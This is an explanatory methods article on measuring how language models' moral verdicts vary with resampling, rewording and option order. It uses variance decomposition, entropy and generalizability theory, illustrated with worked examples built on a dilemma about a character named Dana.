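# Sampling, Wording and Ordering Variance in the Moral Verdicts of Language Models

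## Moral verdicts from language models and why they vary

A language model is a program that continues text. People now ask these programs to judge moral situations, such as whether it was wrong to cancel a visit or who was at fault in a quarrel. Researchers also ask them moral questions, to learn which answers a model tends to give and how closely those answers match people's. Both groups face the difficulty that a model can answer the same moral question differently on different occasions, and that its answer can depend on morally irrelevant details of the question. The methods for measuring this variation and separating its causes come mostly from educational testing and survey research.

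Here is an everyday case, written as a prompt, which is the text a user sends to the model:

> Dana promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday evening Dana's sister, who has the flu but is in no danger, asks for company the next day. Dana cancels on the friend and goes to the sister. Was this morally permissible? Answer with one of these options: permissible; not permissible.

The situation itself, apart from any particular way of asking about it, is the *dilemma*. The option a model chooses in one answer is its *verdict*. Suppose the verdict is "permissible". A researcher who wants to know how firm that is can send exactly the same text again. Each answer to one exact prompt is a *draw*, and the next draw may come out "not permissible", because the model's output is partly random. The researcher can also change the *wording*:

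> Dana had agreed to spend Saturday helping a friend move. The night before, Dana canceled to keep company with a sister who had the flu but was not seriously ill. Was it morally permissible for Dana to do this? Answer with one of these options: permissible; not permissible.

The researcher can also go back to the first text and print "not permissible" before "permissible", which changes only the *option order*.

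Resampling a model, rewording the case and reordering the options can all change its moral verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and gave each post to four models three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time on 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that one model's verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios flipped 14.3% of the time when the options changed places.

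These percentages don't separate the causes of variance, because comparing two prompts also means comparing two sampled answers. Some of the 7.5% would have flipped with no edit at all. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva check for this and find that small edits change verdicts little more than asking again does. But their baseline for asking again is generous, because it counts a post as unstable if any of three runs differs from the others. The flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of three, and these are less likely to differ by chance.

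### From tokens to a verdict

A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Dana's case, the first token may determine the verdict. If "permissible" has a probability of 70%, about three answers in ten will give the opposite verdict. When the model reasons before it answers, the random choices that affect the verdict begin earlier, in the reasoning. An opening sentence about promises, for example, may lead to a different verdict than one about family.

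Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks each token. At 1 the model uses the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift weight to the most likely tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same word every time. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Users also can't always lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and Anthropic had already ruled out non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

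The researcher still has to turn text into a verdict. The simplest way is to restrict the reply, as in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), where the prompt shows two situations, asks which is morally worse and allows only a number in reply. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 models on questions such as whether to tell a white lie. They wrote matching rules that sort each reply into one of two actions, so a single letter counts the same as a full sentence choosing that action. They left out refusals and other invalid replies. If a prompt produced no valid replies, they recorded an even split, so a model that always refuses looks the same as one that chooses each action equally often.

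When a model answers in free text, the answer has to be transcribed into a verdict, often by a second model. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used judge models from two families for this, and the two families agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions that both scored. Transcription is harder with finer categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sorted free-form advice into five categories: narrator at fault, other party at fault, both at fault, neither at fault, and no verdict. Two human readers agreed on 66.1% of a sample weighted towards ambiguous cases, and on 88.7% when they were compared only on whether the narrator bore blame. Some recorded flips may therefore come from the transcription rather than from a change in the model's decision.

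### Variance, standard error and what averaging removes

A single draw may give either verdict, so it is natural to report the *verdict rate*, the share of draws that give a particular verdict. Three calculations show how far to trust a verdict rate.

*Variance* measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. It is the average of the numbers' squared distances from the mean. If Dana's dilemma has exactly four wordings, and a model's true rates of "permissible" under them are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7. The distances from the mean are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, their squares are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and the variance is 0.10 divided by 4, or 0.025. The square root of the variance, about 0.16, is the standard deviation, which expresses the spread on the same scale as the rates.

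The variance of a yes/no verdict depends only on the probability of each answer. If "permissible" counts as 1 and "not permissible" as 0, and *p* is the probability of a 1, the variance of one draw is *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.7, that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the model is evenly split and falls to zero when it always gives the same verdict, so the dilemmas that divide a model most evenly need the most draws.

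The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. For a verdict rate *p* from *n* independent draws of one prompt, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If *p* is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten draws and about 0.014 with a thousand. Halving it takes four times as many draws. Scherrer and colleagues took ten draws per prompt on their ambiguous scenarios. With so few draws, observed rates of 0.7 under one prompt and 0.5 under another could easily come from the same underlying rate, which is one reason to pool several prompts per scenario, as they did.

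But more draws only help with the variation that the draws contain. Suppose a researcher happens to pick the first of the four wordings and takes ten thousand draws. The estimate will settle very close to 0.90, with a standard error of 0.003. That is an excellent estimate of the rate under the first wording and a poor one of the average over all four, which is 0.70. The error of 0.20 has nothing to do with the number of draws, and another ten thousand would leave it where it is. Forty draws, ten from each wording, have a standard error of about 0.07 around the right number. (If the four wordings merely stand in for a larger set of ways to ask, even 0.07 is too small, because the rest of that set went unsampled.)

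The general rule behind this is the law of total variance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies to benchmark scores. Total variance equals the variance of the conditions' averages plus the average variance within conditions. In Dana's case the conditions are wordings. The variance between them is 0.025 and the average of the four values of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.185. These add up to 0.21, which is the variance of any yes/no outcome with a rate of 0.7. So a researcher who sees only the pooled verdicts, 70% of them "permissible", cannot tell whether the wording matters a good deal or not at all. Finding out requires a record of which wording produced which verdict. Generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory that splits error by its sources, starts from such records.

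*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about models that grade other models' work. Repeated sampling at a fixed prompt measures the sampler's noise but not the variation caused by phrasing. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it less often as the number of test items rose. This happened because the intervals narrowed while the error from using a single prompt and a single grading model stayed the same size.

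Wording does not always matter much. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, against 43.8% for the choice of grading model. The 24.3% of moral verdicts that changed with the point of view suggest that moral questions can be much more sensitive to wording, at least when the rewording changes the narrator.

### No answer key

A chemistry exam question has an answer key, so if a model gets it right under one wording and wrong under another, researchers know that the second answer is a mistake and which wording worked better. Dana's dilemma has no such key, so if the verdict changes from "permissible" to "not permissible" when the options change places, nobody can mark either answer wrong, although the change itself is hard to defend. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that researchers have to measure this instability in its own right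 and cannot dismiss it as scatter around a correct answer. Averaging over many prompts gives the model's stance, which is its verdict rate averaged over a stated set of wordings and orders, but does not reveal a moral truth.

Some moral questions come close to having an answer key. About half of the scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues wrote are as clear-cut as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and human annotators picked the better action by majority vote. A model whose verdict varies on these scenarios is plausibly making a mistake. It is harder to tell whether variation is a mistake in contested cases, where verdicts also vary most.

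It can even be unclear whether a moral verdict should have changed. In one of the Reddit posts, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, knowing that caffeine brings on her anxiety. Three of four models found no one at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced the closing question, which asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, with a sentence in which the narrator denied having done anything wrong, and those three models switched to blaming the narrator. Some readers will call that instability, while others will say that the narrator's lack of self-doubt is a fact about the narrator, so the second text doesn't describe quite the same case. There is no answer key to settle the matter, so whoever writes the wordings has to argue that they are equivalent.

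Stable verdicts can't replace an answer key either. The model behind the 14.3% figure was trained further with rewards for its own moral arguments, and its verdicts then flipped in only 6.6% of pairs. But *Consistency Is Not Validity* found that it still sided with whoever told the story almost as often, even when the two parties to one conflict each told it in turn (45.3% before the training and 44.0% after).

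### The precedent in survey research

Survey researchers faced this problem decades ago. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) distinguishes factual questions, whose answers can in principle be checked against an outside source, from opinion questions, whose answers can't. For opinion questions, researchers mostly relied on split-ballot experiments, which give two comparable groups different forms of a question and test whether the answers agree. These experiments can show that the form matters, but usually not which form is better.

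The classic collection of these experiments is *Questions and answers in attitude surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981). In one experiment, some respondents heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and others heard the reverse statement. If wording made no difference, the share agreeing with the first statement should equal the share disagreeing with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Option order affects people too, though usually only slightly. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls and found that an option gained 2.19 percentage points on average from coming last.

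That figure is a net shift across a group of people, in which those who would have switched in opposite directions cancel out, while the 14.3% counts every reversal by one model. Comparing the two therefore does not show that models are worse. *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in models than in people.

Researchers can't easily count individual reversals in people, because a person who hears the same question twice remembers the first answer. Wang notes that with a model, a researcher can draw as many independent answers to one question as the budget allows. Each request must exclude the earlier answers, as it did in the study by Scherrer and colleagues. They also recorded the time of each query, since a company may change the model behind its service during a study.

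Huang collected 1.35 million answers about only twenty dilemmas, each answer to a fresh request with no memory of the others. Sampling this many answers gives precise rates for those dilemmas but no information about dilemmas outside the set. Huang therefore treats the dilemma as the unit of evidence and bases each confidence interval on at most eighteen dilemmas.

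## What it means to estimate a model's moral stance

Researchers have to say what they are estimating before they can say how far off an estimate may be. The target could be, for example, the rate under Dana's first wording or the average over all four wordings. Scherrer and colleagues defined a target for moral verdicts in 2023, and later studies still use it.

### From one prompt to a set of question forms

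For a single prompt, the *action likelihood* of a choice is the total probability of all replies that express it, however the model phrases them. It equals the rate at which the model would give that verdict if a researcher sampled endlessly from one cell, meaning one exact combination of dilemma, wording and option order.

The *marginal action likelihood* extends this to many prompts. The researcher lists a set of question forms that all pose the same dilemma, gives each form *z* a weight *p*(*z*) so that the weights add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

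marginal action likelihood = sum over all forms *z* of *p*(*z*) × (action likelihood under *z*)

This is the chance that the model picks the action when someone chooses a form at random according to the weights. It is the model's stance with the weights made explicit.

Scherrer and colleagues estimated models' moral stances using MoralChoice, a dataset of 680 ambiguous dilemmas and 687 clear ones. The dilemmas test ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not deceive" and "do your duty". They posed each dilemma using three templates. The model had to answer with a letter in "A/B", copy out the action it would take in "Repeat", and say yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other in "Compare". They presented the actions in both orders, which made six forms, and weighted the forms equally. They estimated a stance on each ambiguous dilemma from sixty answers,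 ten per form, and drew five answers per form for each clear dilemma.

Most of the 28 models, all from 2023 or earlier, chose the action that annotators preferred on the clear dilemmas and were uncertain on the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, showed clear preferences even on the ambiguous dilemmas, with splits of about 80 to 20 on average. Some of these preferences were shared, with the stances of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 correlating at 0.75 or more across dilemmas.

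Newer models are much less uncertain. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas to 22 models, using the same six forms and ten draws per form. For most models, stances clustered near 0 and 1, and 19 of the 22 leaned towards keeping the moral rule at stake. They used only dilemmas in which exactly one action breaks the rule, so their selection differs from that of the 2023 survey. But older models in the sample, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave flatter distributions on the same dilemmas, so the change probably comes from the models rather than the selection.

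### Uncertainty within forms and between them

A stance of 0.5 can have several causes. To tell them apart, Scherrer and colleagues used *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a verdict rate *p*, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict and 1, its maximum, when the verdicts are evenly split.

They computed the entropy of the stance itself, which they call the marginal entropy, and also the entropy under each form, averaged over forms. A third measure captures how far the forms disagree. It is the average distance between each form's rates and the overall rates, known as the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their definitions imply an exact identity:

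marginal entropy = average entropy within forms + divergence between forms

The proof starts from the distance for one form, which is the sum, over the possible verdicts, of the form's rate for each verdict times the logarithm of the ratio of that rate to the overall rate. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two. Averaging over forms then gives the marginal entropy minus the average entropy within forms.

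Dana's four wordings have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which give a marginal entropy of 0.88 bits. Of this, 0.79 lies within wordings and 0.09 between them, so wording accounts for about a tenth of the uncertainty. The law of total variance gives a similar share, 0.025 out of 0.21.

The table shows what the identity separates, using two forms with equal weight.

| Type of model | Rates under the two forms | Entropy within forms | Divergence between forms | Marginal entropy | Stance |
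|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided, consistent | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Undecided, consistent | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Decided, inconsistent | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Less decided, less consistent | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last three rows have the same stance and the same marginal entropy. The last row combines some entropy within forms with some between them, but neither can be very high because with two options they can't add up to more than 1 bit. Scherrer and colleagues called a model uncertain above 0.7 bits within forms and inconsistent above 0.4 bits between them. No model could be both, because those thresholds add up to 1.1 bits.

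A low marginal entropy is easier to interpret, because both of its parts must also be low. Where Sauter and Schirmer found stances near 0 or 1, the models must have been both decided and fairly consistent across the six forms.

A model's stance is hard to interpret when the model is confident under every form but inconsistent between forms. In the 2023 survey, three small OpenAI models behaved this way on the clear dilemmas, and Scherrer and colleagues traced the inconsistency to option order and to differences between templates. A model that always picks the action printed first has a stance of 0.5 on every dilemma. This correctly indicates that it favors neither action, but it doesn't mean that the model hesitates, since a user who asks once gets a firm answer. Another model might firmly choose one action under "A/B" and the other under "Compare", perhaps because it misreads one of the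 templates. Its stance is also 0.5, which doesn't match its answers under either template. Telling these models apart requires the rates for each form. Measures computed from the stance alone can't distinguish them, including the share of dilemmas with a stance close to 0.5, which Sauter and Schirmer use to measure indecision.

The split also depends on how the researcher samples. At temperature 0 the entropy within forms is always zero, so any remaining uncertainty appears as divergence between forms. Scherrer and colleagues confirmed this on six models. Small samples also inflate the measured divergence. If a model's true rate is 0.5 under all six forms, ten draws from each will still produce a divergence of about 0.06 bits on average by chance.

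Work on the uncertainty of language models uses the same split under conflicting names. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls the part between paraphrases "epistemic" (due to lack of knowledge) and the part within a paraphrase "aleatoric" (due to chance). *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that reverses these labels when the model's answers depend on how it interprets a question. Naming each part after what the researcher varied is safer.

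### Which wordings count

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for measurements that depend on choices about how to measure. The researcher first defines a *universe of admissible observations*, which contains every condition that counts as making the same measurement. The researcher then estimates the average score over the part of that universe they want to generalize to. For a moral stance, the universe consists of admissible wordings and option orders.

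A short description rarely defines such a set precisely. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a method for detecting whether a model is processing a test. The method relies on prompts that announce an evaluation, but many different prompts fit that description, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. The choices that published descriptions left open in reconstructing the method were the largest single facet in the analysis. "A neutral paraphrase of the dilemma" is just as imprecise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets a better example. It admits only scoring systems with the same training data, procedure and random seed, and lists the two components that may vary.

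Messing counts a prompt variant as admissible only if it keeps the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. In an analysis of a multiple-choice knowledge test, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Messing had left out a fifth variant, which didn't ask for a letter and so produced many answers that were cut off. Including that variant and scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

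By this rule the three MoralChoice templates are not interchangeable, because they require different answer formats. A researcher who follows Messing would treat them as three instruments and vary the wording within each. The description of the dilemma is also the same in all six forms, so they do not measure the effect of rewording it.

For moral questions, the researcher also has to decide whether a changed text is a new wording of the same dilemma or a new dilemma. In one of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. One variation replaces the hostages with "your family", and another adds the hostages' terrified screams. Across the dataset, variations of these kinds mostly moved a model's stance by 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer count them all as morally relevant changes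 to the dilemma. This is plainly right for the family but less clear for the screams, since kidnapped people may well scream whether or not the text mentions it. An analyst who regards the screams as descriptive detail could treat that variation as a rewording, and would then count the same shift as measurement error around one stance instead of a difference between two. Retelling a story from another point of view raises the same question.

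### Fixed and random facets

The researcher must also say whether the conditions in the study represent a larger set. A *random facet* is a sample from a larger set to which the researcher wants to generalize, while a *fixed facet* includes only the levels used in the study. Draws are a random facet because the answers collected matter only as a sample of those the model could give. Option order is a fixed facet when there are two options, because only two orders exist and the study can run both. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) makes the same distinction for essays, treating tasks and raters as random because they represent larger pools, and the two task types as fixed because every version of the test includes both.

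A researcher can treat the wordings as the full set of interest or as a sample from a larger set, and this choice determines what the average estimates. With ten draws from each of Dana's four wordings, the standard error is about 0.07 if the target is the average over exactly those four, but about 0.11 if the target is the average over a larger set from which they were sampled.

A study that puts one wording of each dilemma to a model and then reports what the model "thinks" about promises mistakes evidence about those wordings for evidence about the model's general stance. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies an old warning about this mistake, from psycholinguistics, to claims about GPT-4. In the original thought experiment, one experimenter tests people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds significantly higher scores for nouns. Another experimenter picks different words and finds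 significantly higher scores for verbs. Each has good evidence about the words tested but mistakes it for evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

Calling a facet random doesn't make its levels a good sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies, one of which asks the model to reason step by step, as samples from a broader universe of common strategies. Messing would keep step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor, because it may change what the prompt measures. Three hand-picked strategies also give weak support to any claim about strategies in general.

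A broad question may have no useful answer when each facet has few levels. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) asked whether models would keep their relative positions on safety with a different benchmark or scaffold (the software around the model), so it treated both facets as random. With five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the coefficient for how well the positions generalize was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to answer the question.

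Researchers can use both fixed and random treatments in the same study. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* treats one component as fixed when it reports on the four versions tested, and as random when it projects the effect of adding more. A study of moral verdicts could likewise report the model's stance across the wordings tested, then the wider uncertainty that applies to similar wordings.

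### Who chooses the wordings

The analyst has to choose the wordings and their weights, and critics can object that no neutral choice exists. Scherrer and colleagues concede this. They note that different weights can lead to different conclusions, and that natural weights would require a model of how users ask questions, which they did not have. In Dana's case, equal weights give a stance of 0.70. If most people used the fourth wording, so that it deserved 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the same model's stance would be 0.58. With the 70% on the first wording instead, it would be 0.82.

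The best reply is to publish the set of forms and the rate of "permissible" verdicts for each, so that readers who prefer other weights can apply them. Any weighted average of the rates lies within their range, here 0.5 to 0.9, so no weighting would make "not permissible" the more common verdict. When the rates lie on both sides of 0.5, the majority verdict depends on the weights, and the researcher should say so.

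This protection covers only the wordings in the set, and a set that a model wrote may be narrow. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter their stories under tight limits, such as adding one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and judged that all preserved the central conflict. Such limits make the versions easier to defend as equivalent, but also keep them close to the original. Users leave facts out, ramble and plead their case, so even a precise average over a thousand careful paraphrases may not hold for the stories users write.

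One remedy is to give several people the facts of a case and have each write the question. The resulting wordings would be closer to real use but harder to defend as equivalent, since people add and omit morally relevant details. It may be impossible to get wordings that are both varied and equivalent, so a study should at least report who or what wrote them.

### Whether there is a stance apart from the question

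A deeper objection is that the average describes nothing real, because a model has no stance until someone asks in a particular way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva come close to this view when they conclude that the verdicts are "co-produced" by the form of the story and the set-up of the task. They gave 1,200 versions of their Reddit stories to four models under three protocols. The two protocols that supplied instructions and a list of verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. The third presented the story without instructions, and all three agreed in 35.7% of cases.

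Those numbers probably overstate the problem for typical stories. The sample contained equal numbers of stories from four verdict categories, including "no one at fault", where verdicts are least stable. The bare-story protocol also let a model give advice without a verdict, which rarely happens when it must choose from a list. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, which would be greater in this sample than in the full dataset. Still, noise is unlikely to explain why almost a third of the verdicts differed between protocols that offered the same list.

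The stance is an average, so it exists once the forms and weights are fixed, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it. However, the objection casts doubt on using that average to infer what the model believes. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, likewise cautions that results on moral tests don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

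The effect of the form varies between dilemmas, so it has to be measured for each one. If the divergence between forms is close to zero, a researcher loses little by leaving the form out of the claim, at least for forms like those tested. If the divergence is large, the claim has to name the form, as in "the model calls Dana's choice permissible when that option comes first". Comparisons between models can also depend on the form. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* found, for its own measurement, that the ranking of models changed with the prompt. Fixing the comparison required averaging over more prompts, rather than more test items.

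A stronger check is to use different instruments, such as a rating scale, a choice between two options and free-form advice, and see whether they agree. If they do, it is reasonable to speak of a stance on the dilemma itself. If they don't, the researcher can report a separate stance for each instrument. Suppose a model faults Dana when it has to pick a label but finds no fault when it gives advice. Someone building an advice service would find the two separate results more useful than their average.

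## Splitting the variance with generalizability theory

To decide whether to report one stance on Dana's dilemma or several, a researcher needs to know how much the verdicts vary with the wording, with the option order, and from draw to draw. Generalizability theory offers a way to estimate all three from one set of answers. In *Generalizability Theory* (1981), Shavelson and Webb trace the theory to a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser. Classical test theory had treated a test score as a true score plus a single error term. But a student's essay mark depends on both the topic and the examiner, and a single error term can't show how much each contributes. Cronbach's group replaced the true score with the *universe score*, the average over the researcher's chosen universe of observations, and split the error by source.

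Generalizability theory uses the arithmetic of analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing group averages, to estimate how large an effect is. It isn't used to test hypotheses, as Brennan points out in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003). With enough draws, almost any order effect becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Brennan's 2001 textbook is the usual modern reference, and several of the language-model studies below take their formulas from it.

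### The model for one dilemma

With "permissible" again counted as 1, any single verdict on Dana's dilemma equals

verdict = mean + wording effect + order effect + wording-by-order effect + draw effect

The stance is the overall mean. The effect of a wording or an order is its average minus that mean. Adding the stance, the wording effect and the order effect gives a predicted verdict rate for each cell, and the wording-by-order effect is the cell's actual rate minus that prediction. The draw effect is a single verdict, which can only be 0 or 1, minus the cell's actual rate.

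The equation makes no claim about how a language model works. Each term is simply what the earlier terms leave over, so they always add up. If every wording appears equally often with both orders, the effects are also uncorrelated, and their variances add up too:

total variance = wording variance + order variance + wording-by-order variance + draw variance

Each term on the right is a *variance component*. Brennan notes that splitting the variance this way doesn't require the effects to follow a bell curve, which matters here because verdicts of 0 and 1 never do.

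### Four wordings, two orders, 400 answers

Suppose a researcher gives a second model four wordings of Dana's dilemma, each in both option orders, and takes 50 draws from each of the eight cells. The table shows the rates of "permissible" verdicts.

| Wording | "Permissible" printed first | "Not permissible" printed first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
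| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The four wording means differ from the overall mean of 0.60 by 0.20, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.10. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by four gives a wording variance of 0.025. The order means lie 0.10 above and below 0.60, so the order variance is 0.010.

In the first cell, the mean plus the effects of wording 1 and of printing "permissible" first is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90, which equals the rate in the table. The other seven cells also match, so the wording-by-order interaction variance is zero. Moving "permissible" to second place lowers the rate by 20 percentage points under every wording.

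That leaves the draws. The variance of one draw, *p*(1 − *p*), ranges here from 0.09 in the first cell to 0.25 in the cell with a rate of 0.50. The average over all eight cells is 0.205. So the total is

0.205 (draws) + 0.025 (wordings) + 0.010 (order) = 0.240

This equals 0.60 × 0.40, as it should for a rate of 0.60.

Draws account for 85% of this total, but the components are variances for a single verdict. Averaging 400 draws reduces the draw component to 0.205/400, or about 0.0005. It reduces the wording component much less, because there are still only four wordings.

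### From these wordings to new ones

The value 0.025 describes the spread among the four wordings in the study. If wording is a random facet, the researcher wants the spread in the larger set of wordings from which these four were sampled, and estimating that requires two corrections.

The first concerns the divisor. The mean of 0.60 is calculated from these same four wordings, so they are on average closer to it than to the unknown mean of the larger set. Their squared distances from it are therefore a little too small. Dividing their sum, 0.10, by three instead of four corrects for this on average and gives 0.0333. Order is a fixed facet, so it needs no such correction.

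The second correction removes sampling noise. Each wording mean rests on 100 draws, 50 in each order. Even if all four wordings had the same underlying rate, their observed means would differ by chance, with a variance of about 0.205/100, or 0.00205. The 0.0333 includes this chance scatter as well as the real differences, so the researcher subtracts it:

0.0333 − 0.00205 = 0.031

The square root of 0.031 is about 0.18, so a fifth wording written in the same manner would typically have a verdict rate about 18 percentage points from the average.

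With 100 draws per wording, the noise correction is minor. With two draws per wording, one in each order, the noise would be about 0.10, roughly three times the real wording variance, so the observed spread would mostly reflect chance.

Subtracting noise can also remove too much, as it does in this example. The eight rates are round numbers chosen to fit the additive pattern perfectly, so the observed interaction is exactly zero. A rate from 50 draws has a noise variance of about 0.004, which in real data would make the order effect look somewhat different from one wording to the next even if it were the same. Subtracting this expected noise from the observed zero gives an interaction variance of about −0.004, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

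Shavelson and Webb quote the remedy from Cronbach and colleagues' 1972 book, which is to replace the negative estimate with zero and use that zero in any later calculation involving the component. The zero means that the data can't distinguish the interaction from noise, and a small interaction may still exist. Shavelson and Webb also explain that this remedy makes the estimates too high on average, because it raises the negative ones and leaves the positive ones alone. Bayesian methods avoid the problem by ruling out negative variances from the start, but then the result depends on what the researcher assumed about the variances beforehand.

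### Many dilemmas and what the interactions mean

When the study covers a set of dilemmas, the statistical model also includes a dilemma effect and its interactions with wording and order. Each variance component can then be interpreted in moral terms.

| Component | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| Dilemma | The model permits some acts much more often than others |
| Wording | Some phrasings make it more lenient about every act |
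| Order | It favors one printed position whatever the act |
| Dilemma × wording | Rewording changes which acts it permits more often than others |
| Dilemma × order | Printed position sways some dilemmas and not others |
| Wording × order | Printed position matters more under some phrasings |
| Dilemma × wording × order | The effect of position depends on the particular phrasing of the particular act |

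Draw variance comes on top of these, as before.

The dilemma-by-wording interaction most undermines claims about a model's values. Suppose one phrasing raises the rate of "permissible" by ten percentage points for every dilemma. The researcher can no longer say how lenient the model is, but can still say that it judges lying more harshly than breaking a promise. If the phrasing instead raises the rate for lies and lowers it for broken promises, that comparison may reverse, and the researcher has no better reason to attribute one ranking to the model than the other.

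A study can estimate this interaction only if it *crosses* wordings with dilemmas, using every wording with every dilemma. This is possible for closing questions such as "Was this morally permissible?", which can follow any story. Paraphrases of a story are *nested* within dilemmas, meaning that each belongs to just one. Dana's third wording, for example, has no counterpart in a dilemma about lying. A nested design can't separate a general effect of wording from an effect specific to one dilemma, so it estimates them as a single component.

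Huang gives a moral example of an interaction between verb and order. The study estimated this interaction along with separate effects for the stance, the printed order and the answer words. In one of two matched sets of results, the interaction was −0.11, while the effect of printed order alone was only −0.05. In the other set, the interaction was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. So changing the order can have a different effect under a different verb, and an average order effect would not show this.

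When a study compares several models, every component in the table can also interact with the model. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured how large such an interaction can get for preferences instead of moral verdicts. Eight models judged 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, through five instruments. In one instrument, the models chose between two outcomes, and in another they gave the rate at which they would trade one for the other. The main analysis covered only five models because the other three gave too many unusable replies.

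Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 12.4% was common to all the instruments. The other 87.6% lay in the three-way interaction of model, instrument and outcome, so what set a model apart under one instrument mostly didn't carry over to the next. Hung also ran the calculation on artificial data with no instrument effect. The interaction's share fell below 36.5% in 95% of those cases, so 87.6% is far above what chance produced. The instruments differed much more than paraphrases do, so the figure applies to the choice of answer format, not to small changes of wording.

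### Two ways to estimate the components

The traditional method uses *mean squares*. For each source of variation, the researcher squares its effects, adds them up over all the answers, and divides by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of those effects that are free to vary. In the example, wordings have three degrees of freedom, because once three of the effects are known, the fourth follows. Their mean square is 100 × 0.10/3, or 3.33. The mean square for draws is 0.209. (It is slightly above 0.205 because each cell's 50 draws have only 49 degrees of freedom.)

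The researcher then expresses the expected value of each mean square in terms of the variance components. With order fixed, the expected mean square for wordings is the draw variance plus 100 times the wording variance, since each wording has 100 answers. Setting this equal to the observed value of 3.33 and solving for the wording variance gives (3.33 − 0.209)/100, or 0.031, the same result as before.

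With more facets, the subtraction takes more steps. Smith, Kline and Kline (2024) give the general rule in *GeneralizIT*, a software package for these calculations. Suppose dilemmas are crossed with wordings and a second random facet, such as the day of testing. One starts with the mean square for dilemmas and subtracts the mean squares for dilemma × wording and dilemma × day. Both contain the three-way term, so subtracting both removes it twice, and one adds it back once. Finally, one divides by the number of answers per dilemma.

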